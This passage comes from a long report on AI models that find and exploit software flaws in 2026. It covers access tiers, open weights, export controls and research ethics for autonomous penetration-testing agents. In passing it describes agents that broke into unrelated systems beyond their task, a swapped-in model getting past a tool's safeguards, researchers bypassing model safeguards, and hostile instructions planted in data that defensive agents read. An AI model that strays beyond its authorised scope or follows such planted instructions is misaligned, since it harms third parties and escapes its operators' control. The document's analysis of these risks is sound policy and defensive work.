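The statement gives no figures, and CyberScoop noted that it does not specifically cite secret sources for its timetable, so readers have to take it as the judgement of well-informed officials. The part about the models has held up well, since two models broke into AISI's hardest practice network less than six months later. The statement offers no way to check whether real attacks have increased to match.

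### Who is ahead now

Happe and colleagues conclude that the short-term effect favours attackers. The evidence on repairs supports this conclusion for a large class of software. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Maintainers of the open-source projects it searched would need several times that long to clear their backlog at the current rate. R is therefore larger than H in the inequality for many of these flaws, so defenders have to hope that attackers will overlook them or find them hard to exploit.

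Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at patching them. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and models may close that gap. But a hospital would still have to decide when to shut down its appointment system for an update.

Defenders are ahead where one organisation controls finding, fixing and distributing. Mozilla can search its own browser for flaws, repair them and send the fixes to users within weeks. The same flaw in a small open-source library might wait months for a volunteer to repair it. A scan viewer's manufacturer would then have to add the repaired library to its product, and Eastmere would have to install the new version. A hospital relies on both kinds of software, so it can be safer from attacks on its browsers while being more exposed to attacks on its other software.

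There is little evidence that attackers have already used the delay to do much more harm. No source described here compares the number of successful intrusions before and after the new models appeared. The PHP case offered attackers nearly everything they could want, yet it produced a great many attempts and few known successes in its first days. Attackers may be exploiting other flaws that no one has noticed, but the published record so far mostly supports the sceptics who expected existing attackers to get faster without a decisive gain for either side.

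### Why the long run is disputed

Anthropic hopes the work will end in a permanent advantage for defenders. A repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the fix, so an attacker has to find another. Developers can also search new code for flaws before releasing it, when they can make repairs without coordination or an urgent update. Attackers have no comparable way to stop defenders from improving.

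Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, could go further because it can rule out a kind of flaw altogether. It used to be too slow for most software. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct, for example, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, produced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

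The proofs concern 239 small test programs that developers normally run with fuzzers, which try only some of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. They rule out crashes and memory errors in the parts of each library that the test programs use. They do not show that the rest of the library is safe, or that a program built with it checks a user's permission before opening a patient's record.

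In November, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove deeper properties of a single product, the software that protects messages in Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read those lines because a small program checked them, but people do have to trust about 26,000 others that define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. If a definition omits something important, the software may still be open to attack even though the proof is valid. Even so, the study covered the unmodified code of a widely used program, including its protection against future quantum computers, which suggests that proof could become practical for other important software.

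Better code would not stop intruders who log in with a stolen password, and several of the break-ins described earlier needed only weak or exposed credentials. It also would not help a hospital whose old scanner runs on software the manufacturer no longer supports. Happe and colleagues add that attackers can target defensive agents themselves by putting hostile instructions in the data the agents read.

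They also worry that if beginners no longer do the work that teaches them the profession, there may be fewer experts in ten years who can tell when an agent is wrong. Security staff learn by scanning for vulnerabilities, sorting alerts and reading logs, which are the tasks employers can most easily hand to AI. This prediction is based partly on studies of other professions, such as medicine, and new kinds of training might prevent the shortage.

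Another disagreement is about how many flaws remain. If a program has a limited number, each round of repairs should make the next flaw harder to find, and defenders who keep going will win. Mozilla's experience does not settle this yet. It found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the first search evidently missed most of the flaws. A still stronger model might show that the second search did too. Defenders would have reason for confidence if later models found fewer flaws in the same code.

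## Who should have access to systems that generate attacks

Models now find flaws faster than people repair them, so it matters who can use the models before the repairs are done. A developer has four broad choices. It can publish the model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. It can offer the model to the public through its own service, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. It can lift some of those safeguards for approved users, which is called structured access. Or it can keep the model in-house.

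| Arrangement | Who can use the attack abilities | Who can misuse them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone with suitable hardware | The same people | The developer, once, and afterwards each user |
| General release with safeguards | Hardly anyone, beyond routine defensive work | People who get past the safeguards | The developer, who can change the safeguards at any time |
| Structured access | Approved users | Dishonest approved users, and anyone who steals their access | The developer, sometimes together with a government |
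| No release | The developer's own staff | Insiders and thieves. A model under test can also do damage by itself | The developer |

Keeping a model in-house does not guarantee safety, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It also gives outside defenders nothing. Happe and colleagues still argue that builders should withhold a tool in extreme cases, when it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence, even though this breaks with the hacker tradition of full disclosure. Their example is a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own. The judgement is harder for a model like Mythos, which also finds flaws that defenders want to repair, because nobody can measure before release how much it will help attackers compared with defenders.

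Safeguards let a company sell a model to everyone, but a request to analyse a malicious program looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital or a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". Customers can still use those models to review their own code, repair known flaws and sort alerts. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was the public version of Mythos 5 with the dual-use work blocked. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said at the time that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the safeguards might block some legitimate security work too.

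### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model Mythos Preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners could search their own software and open-source code. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another where they could and promised a public report within 90 days.

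In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic looked for organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense if each repair should protect as many people as possible, but it leaves out Eastmere General, which would benefit only if the maker of one of its systems was a partner and the hospital installed the resulting fix.

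By August, Anthropic was trying to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic therefore began running Claude Security, its scanning service for business customers, on Mythos 5. Customers submit their own code and get back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, each of which a person must approve. An attacker could also use a list of flaws, so this arrangement depends on customers submitting only code that belongs to them.

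On 6 October, Anthropic widened direct access by adding Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The program now has three tiers, and members of Glasswing are moving to the most permissive one. These terms come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants, as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
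|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools, working exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews take longer at present | None. The US government takes part in the review |

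Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and several other uses at every tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw their access if it sees policy violations. Access has still widened greatly since April. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work and may hear back within two days.

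Eastmere's security team could probably get Defense Access and use it to examine a suspicious attachment or confirm a flaw in the scan viewer. To generate an attack on its own network, it would need Red Team Access. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for this access for background checks, proof of an established security programme, and certified testers or other evidence of the team's work. If the hospital relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead, and it needs a further approval before it can work for clients. Organisations that cannot afford testers have the strongest claim to cheap penetration tests, but this programme helps them only with other security work.

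OpenAI also treats users it has vetted differently from the public. Axios reported in June that the company was vetting researchers and organisations to decide who could use models that might speed up their defensive work. Later that month, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

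### Fairness and emergencies

A company that approves users has power over who is well defended. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. About 200 had it by early June. Anthropic estimated at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at best about one in a thousand of them had access.

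The October tiers eased the shortage, but Anthropic still decides who gets access. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company may refuse applicants if it cannot confirm who they are, if somebody could compel them to hand over their access, or if they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable precautions against a leak, but they could also lead Anthropic to turn down a well-run hospital because of the country it is in.

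Anthropic has also tried to help defenders who lack staff. Since 8 October it has offered open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and it has a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. When announcing these measures, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This supports the sceptics' expectation that access would matter less than the capacity to fix flaws.

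A refusal does more harm in an emergency. When a commercial model's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's responders, they analysed the July intrusion with the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers that kind of work, so a company that had enrolled beforehand would be much less likely to be blocked. A company that applied only when it noticed an intrusion could expect an answer in two days, while the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get some refusals, and it would normally keep the records they sent.

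An open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids all these problems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues on similar grounds for keeping a healthy mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need some capable open model, but much weaker evidence that developers should publish every new one, because reading the traces of an attack takes less skill than carrying one out. GLM 5.2 was good enough for the responders even though it was well behind the leading models at exploiting flaws.

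### Why published weights are different

A developer that has not openly released a model's weights can correct a mistake by closing an account or tightening a safeguard the same day. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Safeguards trained into a model have not made up for this. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results. TechInformed reported that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

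Kimi K3 was not very good at developing exploits, scoring 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks that involved the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, it never got its own code to run, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 on average. But the testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models. A criminal using the public versions would have had to get past those safeguards first, but would have had little trouble getting Kimi K3 to help. Moonshot released the weights under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, which may deter companies that fear a lawsuit but is unlikely to deter ransomware gangs.

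Some people therefore want governments to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would need the backing of a ban that also covered open-weight models. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. It compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison supports a ban less than it seems to, because the police can confiscate a gun but cannot find every copy of a file. An American ban would also not bind the Chinese companies that made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

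### Removing attack skills before release

A developer that cannot correct a release afterwards has to take its precautions beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its own apps on 23 October, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, but that its ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and in the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The company removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

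Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

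| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on Kimi K3 by 47.7 percentage points, five-sixths of the gain it would have made without the cuts. This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding of software as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep that understanding. People who download the weights can also train the model further, so they may be able to restore the lost ability. All the figures come from Moonshot's own test, which outsiders cannot check. Still, few developers publish results with and without a precaution, and Maier suggests that others could be asked to do so.

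Moonshot says open weights should not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review.

The comparison with closed models offers limited reassurance because closed models such as Fable block most cyber work for unapproved users. K3.1 Pro could therefore give those users more help than they had before, even if it scores lower than the closed models on a test. DeepSeek's model is a better comparison. If people could already download a model that solved 85.7% of the tasks, one that solves 81% adds little danger. But any developer can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model, which lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest.

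### Export controls and the EU AI Act

Governments tried to restrict attack software long before these models existed. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls for arms and dual-use goods, extended it to intrusion software. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also covers such software. Happe and colleagues report that the Wassenaar controls hindered routine security work, such as sharing details of a flaw across borders or running international bug bounties. Researchers, bounty platforms and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the controls as first written, and the members narrowed them to allow harmless security work.

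The original controls ran into trouble because attackers and defenders use much the same software and need the same information about flaws. Structured access partly avoids this problem by basing access on who the user is. But someone has to check every user, which is practical for a company with a customer list and much less so for a customs service.

The EU AI Act regulates AI on the European market, while other laws cover exports. As adopted in 2024, its Article 2 exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A university could therefore build an attack generator and study it in a sealed laboratory without falling under the Act, but a company that turned the generator into a product would not be exempt.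 Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The Act does not list who may use such models.

### American measures in 2026

The US government began to intervene directly in releases. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Earlier drafts reportedly set this period at 90 days, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The firm also notes that participating developers work with the government to select the partners.

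The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have imposed such licensing only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order relies on none.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers until 1 July.

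Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. No law requires developers to join, but they have a strong reason to do so after watching the government force a competitor's best models offline. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An organisation that the government leaves off its list of trusted partners has no published standard to appeal to.

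These measures work on a company that runs its model as a service. Khawam thinks that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if the government applies them at the right points, since developers lose control once they publish. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of American court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating such models. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises building the amendment's protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

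The day after the June directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. For the next two and a half weeks, defenders everywhere had no access to Anthropic's two best models, while criminals could download GLM-5.2. A hospital that relies on an approved account for its defence would benefit from keeping an open-weight model on its own machines in case the account stops working.

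## Who is responsible, and what research ethics requires

The test incidents of 2026 showed that an approved user with good intentions can still run an agent that breaks into a stranger's system. It may be hard to decide who is responsible for the damage, because several people will have contributed to it and most of them may have done nothing that looked wrong at the time.

### Who answers for an agent

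Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility: a person must have acted freely, and must have understood what they were doing and what would follow. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* notes that many people argue that AI lacks the intentions that accountability requires, and that blame would mean nothing to it. This objection would apply even to an attack agent, which may seem to meet the first condition because it chooses its own steps. *Find the Gap* argues that victims should demand answers from the people who design and use such systems, because those people do understand moral reasons. The main purpose is to get them to act more responsibly in future, rather than to assign blame for the past.

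The simplest rule is to hold the user responsible. Happe and colleagues compare the user to someone who delegates a task to another person and remains responsible for what that person can be expected to do. On this view, the user can never pass all the responsibility to the toolmaker or the model's developer, unless one of them built in something malicious. What a user can be expected to foresee changes with experience. Before July 2026, an operator might have been honestly surprised when an agent with an unsolvable task attacked another company, but an operator who now gives such an agent an open internet connection can hardly claim to be surprised if it does so.

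The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a broader rule, distributed moral responsibility, for harm that results from many morally neutral actions. Everyone whose action helped cause the harm is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override this default. The rule fits Anthropic's test incidents, which began with a misunderstanding between two companies. It also gives everyone involved a reason to check what the others are doing.

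However, saying that everyone is responsible does little to help a victim who needs compensation. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* objects that the theory does not settle how to divide responsibility, especially when nobody knows everything each party contributed. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* adds that dividing it is harder when the people involved work for separate organisations with no common management.

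The debate about autonomous weapons offers a partial answer. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes separating the ways society holds people to account. For example, the company that designed a weapon might have to compensate victims, while the commander who used it loses a promotion. With an attack agent, the user might pay for the damage, while the toolmaker has to correct the tool and warn its other users. Courts or contracts could assign these duties without anyone first deciding who was most to blame.

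### The replaced model

Happe and colleagues test these theories with a thought experiment. A toolmaker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best safeguards available, which keep it away from systems it has no permission to attack. Later, the user replaces the agent's language model, or the model's provider upgrades it. The tool itself has not changed, but the new model can get past the safeguards, and the agent can do things outside its original scope. When the toolmaker built the agent, nobody could reasonably have foreseen this ability or how the model would use it.

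Under Floridi's default rule, the toolmaker would be fully responsible for any resulting harm. Happe and colleagues find this problematic because it assigns accountability retroactively, to a time when the toolmaker could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. The toolmaker still helped cause the harm and may have duties that come with the role, but there is less reason to blame them. Judging toolmakers by outcomes will be harsher here than judging them by what they could have known.

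The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Real toolmakers know that models improve, as Happe and Cito saw with their own agent, cochise. A toolmaker may not be able to predict a particular failure but can expect failures of this kind. They can publish a list of the models they tested and make the tool warn users who connect a different one. A toolmaker who has done this has a much better excuse than one who assumed the model would stay the same.

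Responsibility also depends on who changed the model. A user who chooses to install a new model can test the agent again before using it on a real network. If the provider upgrades the model without notice, the user and the toolmaker may not know it has changed, and only the provider could have warned them.

### Five principles and their conflicts

Theories of responsibility mostly deal with what happens after damage is done. *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (Formosa, Wilson and Richards, 2021) offers five principles for people still planning a test. Four come from medical ethics, and the fifth, explicability, comes from the ethics of AI.

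| Principle | What it requires | Example in a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Use the technology to improve people's lives | The test finds flaws that the owner can fix |
| Non-maleficence | Do not harm people intentionally or leave them worse off overall | The tester does not publish a flaw that criminals could use before there is a fix |
| Autonomy | Let people make informed decisions about how others use the technology in their lives | The owner agrees to the test beforehand |
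| Justice | Treat people fairly and respect their rights | The tester respects other people's property |
| Explicability | Make the work understandable, and make clear who is accountable | The owner can find out what the tester did |

Formosa and colleagues chose five principles over a single moral theory because the main theories can give conflicting answers, and because abstract ideas such as human dignity are hard to apply to a decision about a particular network. The principles have equal standing, but how much weight each one gets depends on the case.

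Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel, tried to crack 600 passwords without permission and succeeded with 48, including a vice president's. Formosa and colleagues have little doubt that he was trying to help the company. But another employee reported the test before he had told senior management, and a court convicted him of three felonies. The convictions stood until 2007. Beneficence was a reason to run the test, but autonomy, justice and explicability were reasons not to do it in secret.

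The principles also conflict when a manufacturer does not fix a flaw that a tester has reported. If the tester stays silent, users remain unaware of a danger that criminals may already be exploiting, but more criminals may learn of the flaw if the tester publishes it. Formosa and colleagues think publication may be right if users can switch to other software, publication does not make criminals much more likely to exploit the flaw, no contract forbids publication and the tester found the flaw in a justifiable way. A principle can also conflict with itself. Justice, for example, requires both strong protection for everyone's data and login procedures that elderly patients can manage.

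This approach has no formula for weighing one principle against another, so two careful people can reach different decisions about the same test. Formosa and colleagues accept this, since they mainly want to train professionals to notice conflicts. But a team could name all five principles without changing its plans.

### A hospital hires a testing agent

Suppose the fictional Eastmere General hires a security firm to run an autonomous agent on its network for a week, while the hospital goes on treating patients.

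The hospital can consent to attacks on systems it owns, and should do so in writing. It is less clear whether the hospital can consent for its patients, who provided their information for treatment. An agent that reaches the patient database might open real records to prove that it got in. Asking every patient for permission would be impractical, but the hospital could plant a few invented records and count the attack as successful if the agent reaches them. Employees also have an interest if the agent sends them deceptive emails. Telling them that a test will happen sometime during the year would respect their autonomy without revealing the date.

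The contract should name the systems the agent may attack, the actions it may take and the hours it may work. The agent also needs these limits in its instructions, but instructions alone are not enough, because in Anthropic's replays, reminders to a model lost much of their effect within a few turns. The hospital also has to block the agent's connections to everything outside the agreed scope.

Beneficence and non-maleficence conflict most sharply over patient safety. A test on the live network is the most likely to find the mistakes an intruder would use, but it could also shut down the program that displays scans while a surgeon needs it. Testing a copy of the network would be safer, although the copy might not include the forgotten password or open port that makes the real one vulnerable. Eastmere could test copies of its clinical systems and run the agent live only on the office network.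 A doctor or nurse should help decide which systems are tested live, because the security team may not know how a ten-minute interruption would affect a ward.

An intruder might well enter Eastmere's network through a supplier's connection, so a test that ignores suppliers is less realistic. But the hospital cannot give permission to attack a laboratory it doesn't own. Unless the laboratory agrees to take part, the agent should stop once it finds a way to reach the laboratory and record that it found one.

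Somebody at the hospital must be able to stop the agent at any hour without first calling the security firm. That person needs to be able to cut the agent's network connection and cancel its passwords. They also need a log of what it has changed, because stopping a test partway may leave systems in a worse state than before. The agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for the log. Asking a person to approve every step would give more control, but a tired employee may soon approve them all without checking.

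The duty to report extends beyond the hospital. The contract should let the firm tell the manufacturer about any flaw the agent finds in the scan viewer. If the agent enters the laboratory's systems by mistake, the hospital and the firm should tell the laboratory at once, even if nobody there has noticed. They may also have to tell patients whose records the agent opened.

Suppose the agent gets into the laboratory's systems on the third day, after the provider has upgraded the model without notice. The security firm could have foreseen that an agent might stray, so it would be reasonable for the firm to compensate the laboratory. The hospital would have to explain why the agent could get through its network. The provider should have announced the upgrade, and the toolmaker should now warn its other customers. Each can act without waiting for the others to accept blame.

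### The Menlo Report and the conference rules

Academic researchers who build attack agents often have no client to set the rules. Their main source of ethical guidance is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It followed a dispute among network researchers over whether they could infiltrate botnets, groups of hijacked computers that criminals control.

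The Menlo Report has four principles. *Respect for persons* means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which usually requires their informed consent. *Beneficence* means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms. *Justice* means distributing the benefits and harms fairly. *Respect for law and public interest* requires researchers to obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results. The first three largely match principles in the framework of Formosa and colleagues, and the fourth partly overlaps with its principle of explicability.

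Conferences can enforce such principles because computer scientists depend on them to publish their work. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They trace the growing interest in ethics partly to scandals, including one in which University of Minnesota researchers deliberately sent vulnerable code changes to the Linux project without the maintainers' consent.

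For 2026, six major security conferences reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but their requirements differed widely. The table is based on a comparison by Happe and Cito. "Conditional" means the requirement applies only to some papers or is only encouraged.

| Conference in 2026 | Separate ethics section | Analysis of who is affected | Weighing of benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Disclosure of flaws found |
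|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | None | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | None | None | Required | None | None |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | None | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None | None | None | None |

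USENIX, the association that runs the first of these conferences, asked authors for up to a page on everyone their work might affect, including society at large. Authors had to describe which harms they had reduced and which they had not, and explain separately why they did the research and why they chose to publish it. Approval from a university's ethics board was not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand computer security. Happe and colleagues suggest boards with a specific mandate to judge whether a new security model could spread dangerous abilities, similar to the oversight of risky biology research.

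The conferences have not settled on one approach. USENIX first made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of papers failed in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of their interviewees feared that too many rules would lead authors to treat the section as a formality and ask a language model to write it. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the section but no longer requires it. It expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for work with new or serious risks. Reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

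The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still requires an ethics statement from every author for 2027, even if it only says that there are no concerns. Authors who develop new modes of attack should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. A committee checks papers that reviewers flag. The builder of an attack agent would probably have to address misuse at both this symposium and USENIX, but at USENIX the requirement now depends more on the reviewers.

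### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito examined how researchers had handled these questions before most of the 2026 rules applied. Their database search returned 215 papers, 35 of which presented an autonomous penetration-testing agent and results from running it. They found another 19 among papers that cited two influential early studies. Happe scored all 54, published between 2023 and 2026, on 11 points drawn from the Menlo Report and the conference rules, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also scored the papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

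| What the papers reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Release of code or offensive prompts | 27 | 50% |
| Both good and bad consequences | 24 | 44% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 | 7% |
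| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 | 0% |

An isolated network protects outsiders during the experiment, but it does not protect them from a criminal who later downloads the agent. Concrete measures against misuse included withholding the code for security reasons, limiting access to it, and giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. If general advice such as hardening systems also counts, the share with measures against misuse rises from 15% to about a third.

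Happe and Cito describe the difference between the 57% of papers that mentioned dual use (31 of 54) and the 15% that reported a concrete measure (eight of 54) as a gap of roughly four to one. But one of those eight papers had not mentioned dual use, so only seven of the 31 that did, fewer than one in four, reported a concrete measure. Papers that released code or prompts mentioned dual use more often (19 of 27) than papers that released neither (12 of 27), so recognising the danger did not go along with withholding the material.

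The audit measures what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. In 23 papers, they did not say whether the code was available, and some of those teams may have withheld it as a precaution. If all of them did, and general advice counts too, researchers took some measure against misuse in as many as 38 papers, so the true number is very uncertain. The finding that half released code or prompts is more certain, because it does not depend on guessing why others did not mention availability.

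Another weakness is that one person did the first scoring, although deciding whether a passage of advice is "specific" or "general" takes judgement. The language models helped to catch mistakes, but the same two researchers made the final decisions, and one of the two influential early studies was their own. By contrast, in the study by Hantke and colleagues, two people coded the calls for papers independently and agreed 96.9% of the time.

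Most of the papers also predate the 2026 requirements, so treating them as violating those requirements would be unfair. Happe and Cito call them a baseline for later comparison. They doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing potential harm without preventing any. An audit of papers from 2027 could test this, although the results would be harder to interpret now that USENIX has relaxed its rule.

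### Why disclosure suits a flaw better than an agent

Coordinated disclosure suits a single flaw because somebody can fix it. Publishing the details does much less harm once most users have installed the fix, so researchers have a reasonable date to wait for.

An agent has no single manufacturer to warn, and no patch will make it harmless. If its builders delay its release by 90 days, the main change may be that better models are available to run it.

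Disclosure rules still apply to individual flaws that an agent finds. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless they can argue convincingly for a delay. The IEEE symposium requires disclosure by the deadline for replying to reviewers, except in unusual cases. But only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, which its authors disclosed. Stricter disclosure rules would not have affected the other 53, which mostly automated known attacks.

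A way to bypass a model's safeguards is more like an ordinary flaw, since the provider can receive a report of it and may be able to block it. None of the nine teams that bypassed safeguards said they had notified the provider, although three other papers recorded warnings to providers about dangerous abilities. Happe and Cito propose a common procedure that would give providers time to respond before the method becomes widely known. It would work best for models that run on the provider's own servers, where the provider can still correct them.

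### Choosing what to publish

Researchers who cannot rely on disclosure have to decide how much of an agent to release. Full release lets other scientists check the results and build on the work, and lets a hospital that can't afford testers try the agent. It also gives criminals permanent access to the agent. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers often argue that their prototypes don't work well enough to be dangerous. This argument was more convincing when models were weaker, and an agent that is safe to release now may become dangerous when run with next year's models.

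Conferences encourage full release because reviewers cannot easily evaluate a program they have not seen. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not share their materials risk immediate rejection. But the 2026 call for papers made an exception for attack methods that criminals could use before defences were in place. That exception suits a flaw that will soon be patched better than it suits an agent, because defences against an agent may never be complete. Under the 2027 call, authors can give "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing material, and are asked to show it to reviewers in confidence if they can.

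With gated release, researchers share the agent only with people they have vetted. Pierazzi, Nasr and their colleagues shared code for generating adversarial examples in a similar way. Other scientists can still test the results, and the researchers can approve more people later. But a small university team may be poor at vetting strangers, and if it accepts only other universities, it shuts out independent testers and hospitals. One dishonest or careless recipient can leak the code publicly.

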